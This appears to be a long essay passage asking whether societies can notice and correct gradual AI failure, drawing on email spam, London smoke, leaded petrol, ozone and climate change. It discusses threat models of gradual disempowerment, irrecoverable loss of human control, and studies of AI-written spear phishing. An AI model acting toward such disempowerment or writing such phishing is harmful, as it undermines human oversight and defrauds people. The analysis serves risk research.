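Even if AI fails slowly, people may prevent the failures that would have warned them. Reducing the risk may be expensive, and few governments would want to pay for it without a clear event to justify the spending. But Christiano warned in *What failure looks like* that a society good at stopping small AI failures might never have a medium-sized one.

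*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, takes a related idea much further. In its example, a rock climber who is certain to fall is four feet above the ground when she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so if she gets it, she will probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

The argument about AI has the same form. Its first premise is that a serious safety failure will occur, which Cappelen and colleagues define as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. The second is that the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome. The third is that safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. If we should also avoid doing what we expect to make things worse, we should not take the safety measures. They call this a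 puzzle because apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion, though they think the argument withstands the obvious objections. They exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, which do not make the instruments more dangerous later.

Christiano worries that people will lose information, whereas the climbing argument would apply even if nobody ever learned from a failure. The climbing argument's weakness is that it judges safety measures by the first failure alone. In a case Cappelen and colleagues discuss, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times deadlier, but it is plainly the right thing to do.

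They answer that AI disasters are not certain in this way, and that the destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself. That may be true, but the case for allowing an early disaster then depends on people learning from it. Elsewhere in the paper, they doubt that people could learn from AI failures fast enough to keep up with the technology.

Aviation suggests a better way to keep the information. The industry meticulously tracks failures that kill nobody, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, and fatal accidents have continued their long decline. Engineers can still learn from an error they catch and repair if they record it. But this answers only part of Christiano's worry. Almost everyone already agreed that plane crashes were worth preventing, so the records went to organisations that were ready to act on them. A warning about gradual AI failure would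 also have to convince people there was a problem, and a database of minor incidents is much less persuasive than a disaster.

The climbing argument also applies only to failures that include a sudden collapse, as in Part II of Christiano's essay and Kasirzadeh's story. It may not apply to relative disempowerment, which might never include an event that kills 10,000 people.

### How long "gradual" is

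Some writers who take gradual failure seriously expect it to be quite fast. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz's response to Kulveit and colleagues, notes that the process is gradual only compared with the standard scenario of a sudden takeover. Mowshowitz cites the writer Benjamin Todd's suggestion that it could take 5 to 10 years, and thinks the point of no return could come even sooner. According to Clarke, Christiano once said he expected the future to be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". If the Industrial Revolution lasted from about 1760 to 1840, the equivalent would take between about ten months and eight years.

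Mowshowitz also quotes a forecast by the AI researcher known as Davidad, who expected an irrecoverable loss of control within 1 to 5 years but human extinction only after 10 to 20, because robotics is difficult. On that forecast, people could live apparently normal lives for ten years or more after the last chance to correct anything. Anyone who measured the time available for correction up to the point of extinction would greatly overestimate it.

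These are informal guesses, and none is based on a model. Kasirzadeh's story, published in 2024 and set in 2040, allows 16 years. But if 5 to 10 years is right, a decision that takes 13 years is too slow, even if detection and implementation are instant.

### How fast people are adopting AI

Surveys from 2026 show that many people already use AI, but far fewer use it regularly. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026) reports that 75% of US adults have used generative AI, up from 45% two years earlier, and that 30% use it every day. The study comes from a technology industry association, which has an interest in high figures. Use at work is less common. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) cites a study by Gallup and two partners that found 28% of employees use AI at least weekly.

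Figures for AI adoption differ so much partly because they measure different things. Brown (2026), in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True*, explains why three measures of American adoption at the end of 2025 came to about 18%, 41% and 78%. The lowest counts every firm equally, the middle one is the share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs, and the highest gives more weight to firms with more employees. Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. In Census Bureau data published in October 2026 and charted by Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, against 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

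Managers have so far reported small effects from AI. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. These answers fit the view that AI spreads slowly through organisations and give little sign that humans will lose control of the economy within five years.

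But growth from this low base is fast. Generative AI accounted for 6.3% of American working hours in May 2026, according to the tracker described in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026). The August 2024 survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cited gave a range of 0.5% to 3.5%. If the two figures are comparable, the share has been doubling every six months to two years, much like the harm in the invented example.

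That growth has to slow eventually. Hours of use are also a poor measure of how much influence people have lost. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish an email gives up very little influence, while an AI system that approves loans without supervision may take up no working hours. The surveys could therefore miss the kind of delegation that matters most.

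## How email spam was contained

Email spam is the best historical example for the adaptation argument because it is an adversarial harm, one whose source changes to defeat countermeasures. Spammers rewrote their messages when filters began to catch them, and switched to new computers when email providers blocked the old ones. Spam made up about 88% of all email in 2010, according to *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012). Yet people kept using email, and most now see only a small part of the spam sent to them.

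### Why early email was open to abuse

Engineers designed email for a small community of researchers who had little reason to deceive one another. Under the protocol they published in 1982, the sending computer could give any return address, and the receiving computer could not check it. Blocking a spammer's address therefore achieved little, because the spammer could invent another.

Sending email was also almost free. A company that advertises by post pays for printing and postage on every letter, but emailing a million people costs hardly more than emailing ten. In 1978 a marketing manager at the Digital Equipment Corporation sent an advertisement to about 400 users of the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. Many of them complained, which was enough to discourage imitators in such a small community. Once millions of people were online, complaints did not deter anonymous senders.

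Spammers could make money from tiny response rates because sending cost so little. Computer scientists who infiltrated one spam operation in 2008 found that almost 350 million messages advertising an online pharmacy led to 28 attempted purchases, worth about $2,700 in total. A business that paid postage could not survive on so little revenue per message. With margins this thin, even a slight increase in the cost of sending could make spam unprofitable.

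Early attempts to stop spam worked poorly. In 2003 the United States Congress banned false sender information in commercial email and required advertisers to let people opt out, but spammers who hid their identities or worked abroad could ignore the law. In January 2004 Bill Gates predicted that spam would be solved within two years, but six years after his prediction it still made up most of the world's email.

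### How a filter scores a message

The first filters followed handwritten rules, such as blocking every message that contained the word "Viagra". Spammers could guess the rules and avoid them. In the early 2000s, developers turned to statistical filters, which learn from examples of spam and legitimate mail by comparing how often each word appears in the two groups.

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Ratio |
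|---|---|---|---|
| pharmacy | 20% | 1% | 20 |
| discount | 15% | 3% | 5 |
| meeting | 1% | 10% | 0.1 |

To score a message, the filter starts with the odds that any message is spam and multiplies them by the ratio for each word it finds:

odds of spam = starting odds × ratio for word 1 × ratio for word 2 × …

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the starting odds are 1. A message that contains "pharmacy" and "discount" then has odds of 1 × 20 × 5 = 100, which is a probability of 100/101, or about 99%. A provider that blocks everything above 95% will block this message. The method is known as naive Bayes, and it works well despite its naive assumption that each word is independent evidence, when words like "pharmacy" and "discount" often appear together.

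A spammer can attack this calculation in two ways. One is to write "ph4rmacy", which people can still read but the filter has never seen. The filter can then use only "discount", so the odds fall to 5 and the probability to 83%, and the message gets through. The other is to add innocent words. If the original message also contains "meeting", the odds fall from 100 to 10 and the probability to 91%, which is also below the threshold.

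The misspelling works only for a while. Once users have reported enough of these messages, the filter might find "ph4rmacy" in 0.5% of spam and 0.01% of legitimate mail, a ratio of 50. The odds that the disguised message is spam then rise to 50 × 5 = 250 to 1, or 99.6%, so the filter now catches it and gives it a higher spam probability than it gave the original. The spammer can switch to another misspelling, but only one that customers can still read.

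### Moves and countermoves

Spammers next put their text into images, where filters that searched for words could not detect it. Developers responded with software that reads text in images and recognises copies of a known image. Spammers then warped the letters and added random specks so that no two copies were identical.

Webmail companies such as Yahoo also added a button for reporting spam, and each report gave their filters a new example. One person's report could protect thousands of others who had received the same message. Spammers responded by opening accounts with these companies, sending spam to themselves and marking it as legitimate. The companies then had to work out which accounts to trust, for instance by giving less weight to those that regularly disagreed with everyone else.

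Blacklists record the network addresses of computers that have sent spam, so a provider can refuse a connection before it receives any text and has no message to interpret. Rao and Reiley report that Yahoo rejected 80% of its incoming mail this way in 2011. Worldwide, 88% of email was spam in 2010. If the same share applied to Yahoo and every rejected message was spam, then for every 100 incoming messages, Yahoo's other filters had to find only 8 spam messages among the remaining 20.

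*Click Trajectories*, a 2011 study by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, describes how blacklists and the closure of badly secured mail servers pushed spammers towards botnets, networks of ordinary people's computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. Blocking one infected computer makes little difference when thousands of others can send the same message. By 2011, botnet operators commonly rented their networks to spammers.

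Defenders also attacked the botnets. In March 2011, Microsoft and American law enforcement officers seized the servers that controlled Rustock, one of the largest. The takedown coincided with a fall of about a third in the world's spam. Such reductions were often temporary. In November 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, a company that hosted the servers controlling several botnets. Spam fell by more than half almost at once but recovered over the following months.

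Spammers also sent messages from webmail accounts, because few providers would block all mail from Yahoo or Hotmail. To stop spammers from opening accounts automatically, the webmail companies required new users to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle such as reading distorted letters that was easy for people and hard for the software of the time. Spammers hired people in low-wage countries to solve the puzzles for about a dollar per thousand.

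CAPTCHAs could still help even if spammers could get them solved for $1 per thousand. Suppose a webmail company closes each spammer's account after 100 messages. Sending 350 million messages would take 3.5 million accounts, and solving the CAPTCHAs alone would cost $3,500. The messages in the 2008 experiment produced only $2,700 worth of orders, and spammers typically kept just 30–50% of sales as commission.

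Sender authentication dealt with a weakness in the original email protocol, which did not verify who sent a message. The owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, can publish a list of the computers allowed to send its mail and attach a digital signature to each message. The owner can also tell other providers to reject messages that fail these checks. In February 2024, more than 40 years after the original protocol was published, Gmail and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their mail.

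Authentication proves which domain a message came from, but not that the domain's owner is honest. Domains cost less than a dollar each in bulk when Levchenko and colleagues wrote, and spammers can register their own and authenticate their mail correctly. But authentication makes it harder for them to exploit a bank's reputation by forging its domain, and a newly registered domain has no reputation.

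### The cost of the contest and the search for a bottleneck

These defences were expensive. Rao and Reiley estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about 100 times the $200 million that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in worldwide. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) explains that the estimate combines the cost of anti-spam technology with the cost of users' time, so it depends partly on how a few seconds of someone's attention are valued. Other writers at the time often cited a higher figure of $50 billion.

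Most work against spam went into stopping messages from reaching people. Levchenko and colleagues looked instead for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam over three months in 2010, visited the advertised sites, and placed more than 100 orders for medicines, herbal products, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. This let them trace each sale from the link in the message to the bank that received the payment.

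Spammers could easily replace most of what they used. Thousands of companies sold web hosting, and criminals could rent infected computers in Asia for $5–10 per thousand. One Russian registrar had sold almost 40% of the advertised domains, but about 900 others could sell new ones. Payments were far more concentrated. The 76 purchases with usable payment data went through only 13 banks, and three of these, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for over 95% of the goods the spam advertised.

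Replacing a bank took days or weeks, because the new bank, a payment processor and a card network all had to run checks. Few banks would knowingly take these sellers as customers. When Levchenko and colleagues placed more orders over the next four months, many of the sellers were still using the same banks. They name nine that had switched. Six of these had moved to banks already in the study, and the other three had moved to a single bank that was new to it.

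Levchenko and colleagues therefore proposed that American banks refuse to settle certain card payments with blacklisted banks. Investigators could update the blacklist by making a few purchases, faster than sellers could find new banks. Spammers could usually change their methods more cheaply than defenders could respond, and the blacklist would have reversed that. But the proposal faced political obstacles, and some of the sales may have been legal where the banks were based. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that closing the banks might not end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

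### What "contained" means

Spam still made up 44.99% of the world's email in 2025, according to Kaspersky (2026). Kaspersky sells security software, so it has an interest in presenting the threat as serious. Its figure is not directly comparable with the 88% for 2010, which comes from other measurements. A better comparison is Kaspersky's own figure of 56% for 2017, reported by Bisson (2018). By Kaspersky's figures, spam fell from about 1.3 messages for every legitimate one in 2017 to about 0.8 in 2025.

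The decline in spam is real progress, but nearly half of the messages people received would still be spam if providers switched off their filters. Containment mostly means that providers reject spam or move it to a folder that few people open. The burden on users has fallen much further than the amount of spam, and it stays low only because providers keep working at it.

The fight against spam may also have helped concentrate email in a few large companies. The three largest webmail companies' share of the market grew from 55% to nearly 85%, according to Rao and Reiley. Large companies have an advantage in fighting spam because they see more messages and collect more reports from users. Other features, such as free storage, also attracted customers, so spam does not explain all of the growth. People now depend on a few companies to decide which messages reach them, and a small organisation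 that runs its own mail server depends on those companies to accept its mail.

Phishing, in which criminals impersonate someone trustworthy to obtain passwords or money, has not declined in the same way. The industry group APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* counted 3.76 million attacks in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025. Its counts depend partly on users forwarding suspicious messages, which some email systems now block, a safeguard that can leave researchers with worse information about the attacks.

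### Where the fraud went

Losses from online crime have risen steeply while providers have kept spam under control. People reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), 26% more than the year before and about five times the 2020 figure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects its own reports from consumers, counted $15.9 billion in fraud losses for 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Adding the two totals could count some losses twice, and both omit the losses of the many victims who never report them.

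Much of this fraud now starts outside email. Reported losses to scams that began on social media reached $2.1 billion in 2025, about eight times as much as in 2020, according to the FTC. Losses to scams that began by email were $569 million, less than losses to scams that began by phone call or by text message, according to FTC data in Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025*. Email was still the second most common contact method in the fraud reports, but it accounted for a small part of the money lost.

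These figures fit the idea that better email filters pushed fraud into other channels, but they do not prove it. Social media also gave criminals new advantages, such as detailed profiles of possible victims and targeted advertising. Some of the growth would probably have happened even without better filters.

The largest losses through email now come from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier, often from a hijacked account, and asks an employee to send money. Victims filed 24,768 complaints about it in 2025 and reported $3.05 billion in losses, an average of about $123,000 per complaint, compared with about $1,100 for ordinary phishing and spoofing. A criminal who can earn that much from one message does not need to send 350 million of them, so small increases in the cost of sending do not deter this kind of fraud.

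Payment has also changed. The sellers Levchenko and colleagues studied needed a bank that would accept credit cards, but a victim can transfer cryptocurrency without one. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion of the FBI's total for 2025, more than half.

### Phishing written by AI

Language models remove one limit on targeted fraud, the time a person needs to research a victim and write a convincing message. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested AI-written phishing emails on 101 volunteers. Ordinary scam emails got 12% of recipients to click a link, while emails written by human experts and emails produced by AI without human help each got 54%. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) describes a larger study of 9,000 people at a university,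 in which AI-written messages that appeared to come from inside the university worked as well as those written by communications professionals.

Personal details make phishing emails somewhat more persuasive. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, write phishing emails for 180 American workers. Some emails mentioned only the person's workplace. Others added the person's name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a colleague and a shared project. With each step, the odds that workers said they would click rose by 28%, roughly doubling from the least to the most personal emails (1.28³ ≈ 2.1). Wrong or vague details made some emails less convincing. The workers knew the emails were simulated and only said what they would do, so the study did not measure how many would click at work.

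Among people in the study who did not intend to click, the more personal messages led to fewer reports and more deletions. If people behave the same way at work, filters that rely on users' reports will get fewer examples of the messages that are hardest to recognise.

AI has already changed ordinary spam without obviously breaking the filters. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports a study of emails from February 2022 to April 2025, which the security company carried out with researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago. The researchers trained software to detect AI-written text and measured its false alarms on emails from before ChatGPT's release, which they assumed people had written. By April 2025, AI was writing about 51% of the spam but only about 14% of the business email compromise messages. Spammers used it to improve their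 English and to produce many versions of the same message.

Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, was not worried about AI-written spam as long as it remained text, according to Shein (2025) in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*. Providers also judge a message by the computer and domain that sent it, which better writing does not change. But filters that depend on wording are more vulnerable. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* cites research in which existing detection systems failed to protect people adequately against phishing messages that AI agents had rephrased.

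Official loss figures are a poor guide to how much harm AI has caused. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million, or about 4%, of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Most of that came from investment fraud, with $30 million from business email compromise and $10 million from phishing. These are probably large underestimates, because victims can only report AI if they realise that the criminal used it, and the FBI notes that many do not realise how far AI may be involved. Although complaints and messages are not directly comparable, victims mentioned AI in only about 0.5% of their complaints about business email compromise, while the Columbia and Chicago researchers attributed 14% of such messages to AI.

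### The conditions that helped

Several conditions helped defenders against bulk spam, and they may or may not hold for AI. One was that recipients could instantly recognise spam, such as an unwanted advertisement for pills, so each report gave the filter a reliable example. By contrast, an employee who receives a false invoice that seems to come from a regular supplier may not discover the fraud until the real supplier asks for payment.

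Filtering mistakes also did little harm. A missed advertisement briefly annoyed the recipient. Hiding a legitimate message was worse, but the recipient could often find it in the spam folder. Providers could therefore try new methods on real mail, see what went wrong and adjust them the next day. This trial and error is riskier with business email compromise, where a single missed message may cost a company more than $100,000.

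Large webmail companies gained by protecting their users from spam, because people preferred a service with less of it and rejecting it saved storage and computing power. Each company could act alone, without the kind of international agreement that has taken so long for autonomous weapons. Social media companies have less incentive to protect users, because many scams begin with advertisements that the companies are paid to run.

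Finally, defenders controlled delivery. Every email passes through the recipient's provider, which can inspect and refuse it before the recipient sees it. Phone companies, by contrast, have to connect a call before anyone speaks, so they can judge the number but not the conversation. WhatsApp, which ranked second to Facebook in the FTC's figures for losses by social media platform, cannot filter the wording of private messages on its servers because encryption prevents it from reading them in transit.

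## How societies responded to pollution

Email providers could each protect their own customers from spam, but nobody could clean a city's air for only some of its residents. A Londoner who gave up a coal fire bore the full burden of the change but still breathed the neighbours' smoke. Reducing pollution therefore usually took laws or treaties, so it is better evidence than spam of whether people who see a harm can act together (premise 3 of the adaptation argument). Urban smoke, leaded petrol, ozone depletion and climate change turned out very differently.

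### London's smoke

People in England complained about coal smoke for nearly seven centuries before Parliament dealt with it. *A chronology of global air quality* (Fowler, Brimblecombe et al., 2020) traces English legislation back to 1273, when an act prohibited the use of coal as "prejudicial to health". In 1661 the writer John Evelyn proposed moving breweries and lime kilns out of London. Early lawmakers had no way to enforce such ideas, and nobody could measure the smoke. Victorian governments had inspectors and some measurements but hesitated to burden industry. Parliament restricted the fumes from alkali works in 1863, but the number of works grew so much that total pollution did not fall much.

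By the 1920s, ignorance was no longer the main obstacle to reducing smoke. *Smoke and Health*, a June 1923 editorial, pointed out that bronchitis deaths in Scotland fell to 3,971 in 1921, the year of the coal strike, from an average of 5,000 a year over the previous five years, then rose to 5,224 in 1922. A fall of a fifth is what one would expect if smoke was killing people, though a single year's fall could be chance. Smokeless fuel could already sell at the same price as ordinary coal. Yet the London County Council had just declined to ask the health minister for a law, saying that the boroughs were the proper authorities. There were more than two dozen boroughs, and the editorial called it hopeless to expect them all to agree.

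Hanlon (2024), in *London Fog*, estimates that fogs caused at least one in every 200 deaths in London between 1866 and 1965. Spread over a century, these deaths attracted less attention than those from a few days of unusually thick smog in December 1952.

Even after the London fog of 1952, people were slow to see what had happened. Roy Parker, a professor of social policy who was a student in London at the time, described the delay at a seminar recorded in Berridge and Taylor's *The Big Smoke* (2005). Newspapers wrote about stranded trains, cancelled football matches, street crime and the death of prize cattle at an agricultural show. After six weeks, the council's chief medical officer reported 445 excess deaths for one week. National statisticians took ten weeks to arrive at about 4,000, the figure their chief, Logan, gives in *Mortality in the London Fog Incident, 1952*. Fowler and colleagues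 now put the toll at about 12,000. The difference comes mostly from deaths in the following months, which the government had blamed on influenza.

Harold Macmillan, the minister responsible for clean air, resisted calls for an inquiry until May 1953. His priority was to build 300,000 houses, and his ministry had one civil servant working on air pollution. About 12 million household grates could not burn smokeless fuel, and the Conservative Party feared that voters would punish it for interfering with their fires. Some also hoped that nuclear power and the end of steam trains would solve the problem without a law. Parker thinks Macmillan gave way because of fear of another deadly smog the next winter and pressure from Conservative members of Parliament who wanted the country to depend less on coal, partly to weaken the miners' union. A backbencher, Gerald Nabarro, proposed the bill that led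 to the Clean Air Act of 1956.

Smoke and sulphur dioxide in London's air fell by 60% between 1962 and 1975, according to Fowler and colleagues, but some of the pollution had only moved. The electricity industry closed power stations in the cities and built larger ones in the countryside, many with chimneys 200 metres tall. The chimneys spread sulphur dioxide so widely that some of it came down as acid rain in Scandinavia, where fish populations collapsed in the most acidified lakes and rivers. Britain's total emissions kept rising into the 1960s, and none of the large new stations removed sulphur dioxide from its smoke until 1988. London's air was no longer a good measure of the harm that British coal was doing. Dealing with the remaining harm took a separate round of science and diplomacy, which led to a treaty on sulphur in 1985.

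### Lead in petrol

Horse manure was an urban pollution problem that went away without a deliberate solution. In the late nineteenth century, New York's 100,000 horses produced about 1,000 tonnes of it a day, and people expected the problem to get much worse. Motor vehicles then replaced the horses within a few decades. This was close to automatic adaptation, since people bought cars for their own convenience and cleaner streets were a side effect. However, cars soon ran on leaded gasoline, which poisoned people.

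In the early 1920s, chemists at General Motors found that a compound called tetraethyl lead made engines run more smoothly. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924, five workers died after exposure to the compound at a plant in New Jersey, and public health specialists warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. Several cities and states briefly banned the fuel. In 1926, however, a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for banning it and recommended further research, most of which the industry then paid for.

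The deaths in New Jersey showed that the concentrated additive was dangerous to the people who made it. This warning suggested the wrong remedy, because manufacturers could make their factories safer without changing the petrol. Drivers and pedestrians breathed in much smaller amounts, which did not make them visibly ill straight away.

Almost all the petrol sold in the world contained lead until the 1970s, according to East Coast Radio's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*. The United States began to limit lead in petrol in 1973. From 1975, most new American cars needed unleaded petrol because lead would have ruined the catalytic converters fitted to reduce other exhaust gases. Lead in American air fell by 98% between 1980 and 2005, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's national summary, *Air Quality*. Many poorer countries took much longer. The United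 Nations began a campaign against leaded petrol in 2002, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, according to UN News's *End of leaded fuel use a 'milestone for multilateralism'*.

Removing lead from petrol did not reverse the harm to people who had already been exposed. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of the 2015 US population by a total of about 824 million points, or 2.6 per person. The exact figure is uncertain because it relies on an assumed relationship between lead in the blood and test scores. A loss of two or three points is impossible to notice in any one child, so without blood tests and large studies, nobody would have known that it had happened.

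### The ozone layer

Of the four cases, ozone depletion best supports the adaptation argument, because the warning came before anyone had observed the harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the stratosphere and break apart in ultraviolet light. The chlorine they released would destroy ozone, which protects life on the ground from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 based on this theory.

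Other governments were less convinced until 1985, when British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and every country has since ratified it, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The first version only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, but later amendments required a nearly complete phase-out.

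The ozone layer has recovered more slowly than governments acted. Ozone-depleting chemicals peaked around 2000, and the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to a 2022 assessment cited by WMO. Weather can still make the ozone hole very large. In 2026 it was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring because the winds that trap cold air over Antarctica were unusually strong, according to NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency. A NASA ozone scientist estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chemical levels had been as high as in 2000.

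The treaty has also needed fixing. After 2010, atmospheric measurements began to show unreported production of CFC-11, one of the gases it bans. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* found that the effect on ozone up to then was probably very small, but that recovery could be delayed by about two years if manufacturers had put most of the gas into insulating foam, which releases it slowly.

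A mistake in the treaty may matter more than that breach. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that the drafters exempted chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because they assumed only 0.5% would escape. About 3.6% now escapes, and this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years. The wrong assumption went uncorrected for decades in what many people consider the most successful environmental treaty ever. It did limited damage because most of the treaty worked and scientists kept measuring.

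### Climate change

In 1965, President Lyndon Johnson's scientific advisers warned that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could change the climate in harmful ways. According to Clarke, scientists reached a consensus in the 1990s that human emissions were contributing to climate change. Governments agreed on a framework convention in 1992, but it set no binding limits on emissions. In 2024, the world emitted over 60% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than in 1990.

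Clarke blames the delay on short-term incentives, lobbying and genuine disagreement about whether there was a problem, and thinks it lasted until some of the damage was irreversible. London's smoke clears within days when people stop burning coal, but much of the carbon dioxide from that coal stays in the atmosphere for centuries. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change concluded in 2021 that sea levels would keep rising for centuries even if emissions fell sharply.

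Societies have taken some action on climate change. The cost of solar power fell by roughly 90% during the 2010s, partly because governments had subsidised it when it was expensive. Projections of warming this century have also come down since the Paris Agreement in 2015. Societies may still avoid the worst outcomes, but it is too late to avoid serious harm. Because the adaptation argument concerns only catastrophe, climate change is not yet a clear counterexample to it.

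### Comparing the delays

The table counts from the first clear warning, which is easier to date than the start of the harm.

| Case | First warning | Main decision | Years to decide | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London smoke | 1273 | Clean Air Act, 1956 | 683 | Smoke fell by 60% between 1962 and 1975 |
| Leaded petrol | 1920s | First US limits, 1973 | About 50 | Last sale for cars 48 years later |
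| Ozone depletion | 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 | Chemicals peaked about 13 years later |
| Climate change | 1965 | UN convention, 1992 | 27 | Emissions higher than in 1990 |

The starting dates are debatable. The response to smoke took 33 years counting from the 1923 editorial, and less than four counting from the great smog of December 1952. The later date makes the response look faster, but people had been dying from the smoke long before then, and the response lag includes the time it takes to notice the harm.

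The deaths from London's smoke were irreversible, but the long delay did not make the air harder to clean, so the city could have cleaned it in any century. People had less time to protect the ozone layer, since CFCs persist for decades, and they have even less time to address climate change. The smog is evidence about a harm that societies can try to fix any number of times, though many people cite it as evidence that slow harms in general get corrected. Gradual AI failure may not allow unlimited attempts.

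### Whether growth cleans up after itself

Total American emissions of the six main air pollutants fell by 78% between 1970 and 2025, even though the economy grew by 349% and Americans drove 197% more miles, according to the EPA. These pollutants do not include carbon dioxide. In 2025, 115 million people still lived in counties that exceeded at least one air quality standard. Ground-level ozone, the main ingredient of summer smog, was only 8% lower than in 2010, and the daily measure of coarser particles was 23% higher.

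Some economists have seen a general law in figures like these. On their view, pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once it becomes rich enough to want clean air. They call this pattern the environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested in the 1950s that income inequality rises and then falls as economies develop. A common version of the equation is

ln(*E*) = *a* + *b* ln(*Y*) + *c* (ln *Y*)²,

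where *E* is emissions per person and *Y* is income per person. If *b* is positive and *c* is negative, emissions rise at first and then fall, with the turning point at *Y* = exp(−*b*/2*c*). With the invented values *b* = 9 and *c* = −0.5, emissions would peak at an income of e⁹, or about $8,100.

*Economic Growth and the Environment* (1995), by Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger, provides the best-known evidence. It compares air pollution in cities and water pollution in rivers with national income across many countries. Most of the pollutants got worse and then better as income rose, usually turning before income reached $8,000 per person in 1985 dollars. Grossman and Krueger suspected that pollution fell mainly because richer citizens demanded stricter rules and got them, and they warned that the pattern was not inevitable.

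David Stern, an environmental economist, was more sceptical in *The Rise and Fall of the Environmental Kuznets Curve* (2004). He argued that the statistical evidence was weak and that total emissions often behave differently from the air in cities. Building tall chimneys, as London did, or moving power stations to the countryside cleans a city's air without reducing emissions. The turning point also depends heavily on which countries a study includes. Stern and Michael Common estimated that sulphur emissions peaked at an income of about $9,000 per person when they looked at rich countries alone, but at more than $100,000, far above the average income in almost any country, when they included the rest of the world.

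Stern found that developing countries sometimes adopted rich countries' pollution standards within a few years, at much lower incomes than the environmental Kuznets curve would suggest. Pollution levels depended on whether cleaner technology and stricter rules spread faster than the economy grew.

Global emissions of sulphur dioxide peaked around 1990, while those of ammonia have kept growing, according to Fowler and colleagues. Ammonia comes largely from farming, and governments have done little to control it. The world economy grew while both trends unfolded, so growth alone cannot explain the difference.

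If Grossman and Krueger are right about the political link, growth helps reduce pollution because people want a cleaner environment as they get richer, and governments respond. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that response even while the economy booms, so the wealth AI creates may not pay for correcting its harms.

### What the corrected harms had in common

The effects of smoke, lead and CFCs all became measurable, and the measurements persuaded people who had doubted or underestimated the harm. This could take a long time, because showing the harm from London's smoke required reliable death statistics, and showing lead's effect on children's intelligence required blood tests. Scientists were measuring ozone before CFCs had done much damage, which is one reason the response to ozone depletion was much faster.

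Affordable substitutes were also available. Refineries could make petrol without lead, and chemical companies could sell other gases to refrigerator makers. But an affordable substitute is not enough. Smokeless fuel was on sale in the 1920s, at the same price as coal by the editorial's account, yet London kept burning coal for another 30 years, partly because no authority could make everyone switch. Parliament provided that authority in 1956, and the EPA provided it for American petrol. No world government exists to do the same for ozone, but the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave them a reason to join.

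Shocking events helped less consistently. The great smog and the Antarctic ozone hole prompted governments to act when they already had some idea of what to do. The deaths in New Jersey did not stop leaded petrol, and the United States later acted against it without any comparable disaster. Britain did not act until after its own great smog, although earlier fogs had killed 64 people in Belgium in 1930 and 20 in Pennsylvania in 1948, by Logan's count.

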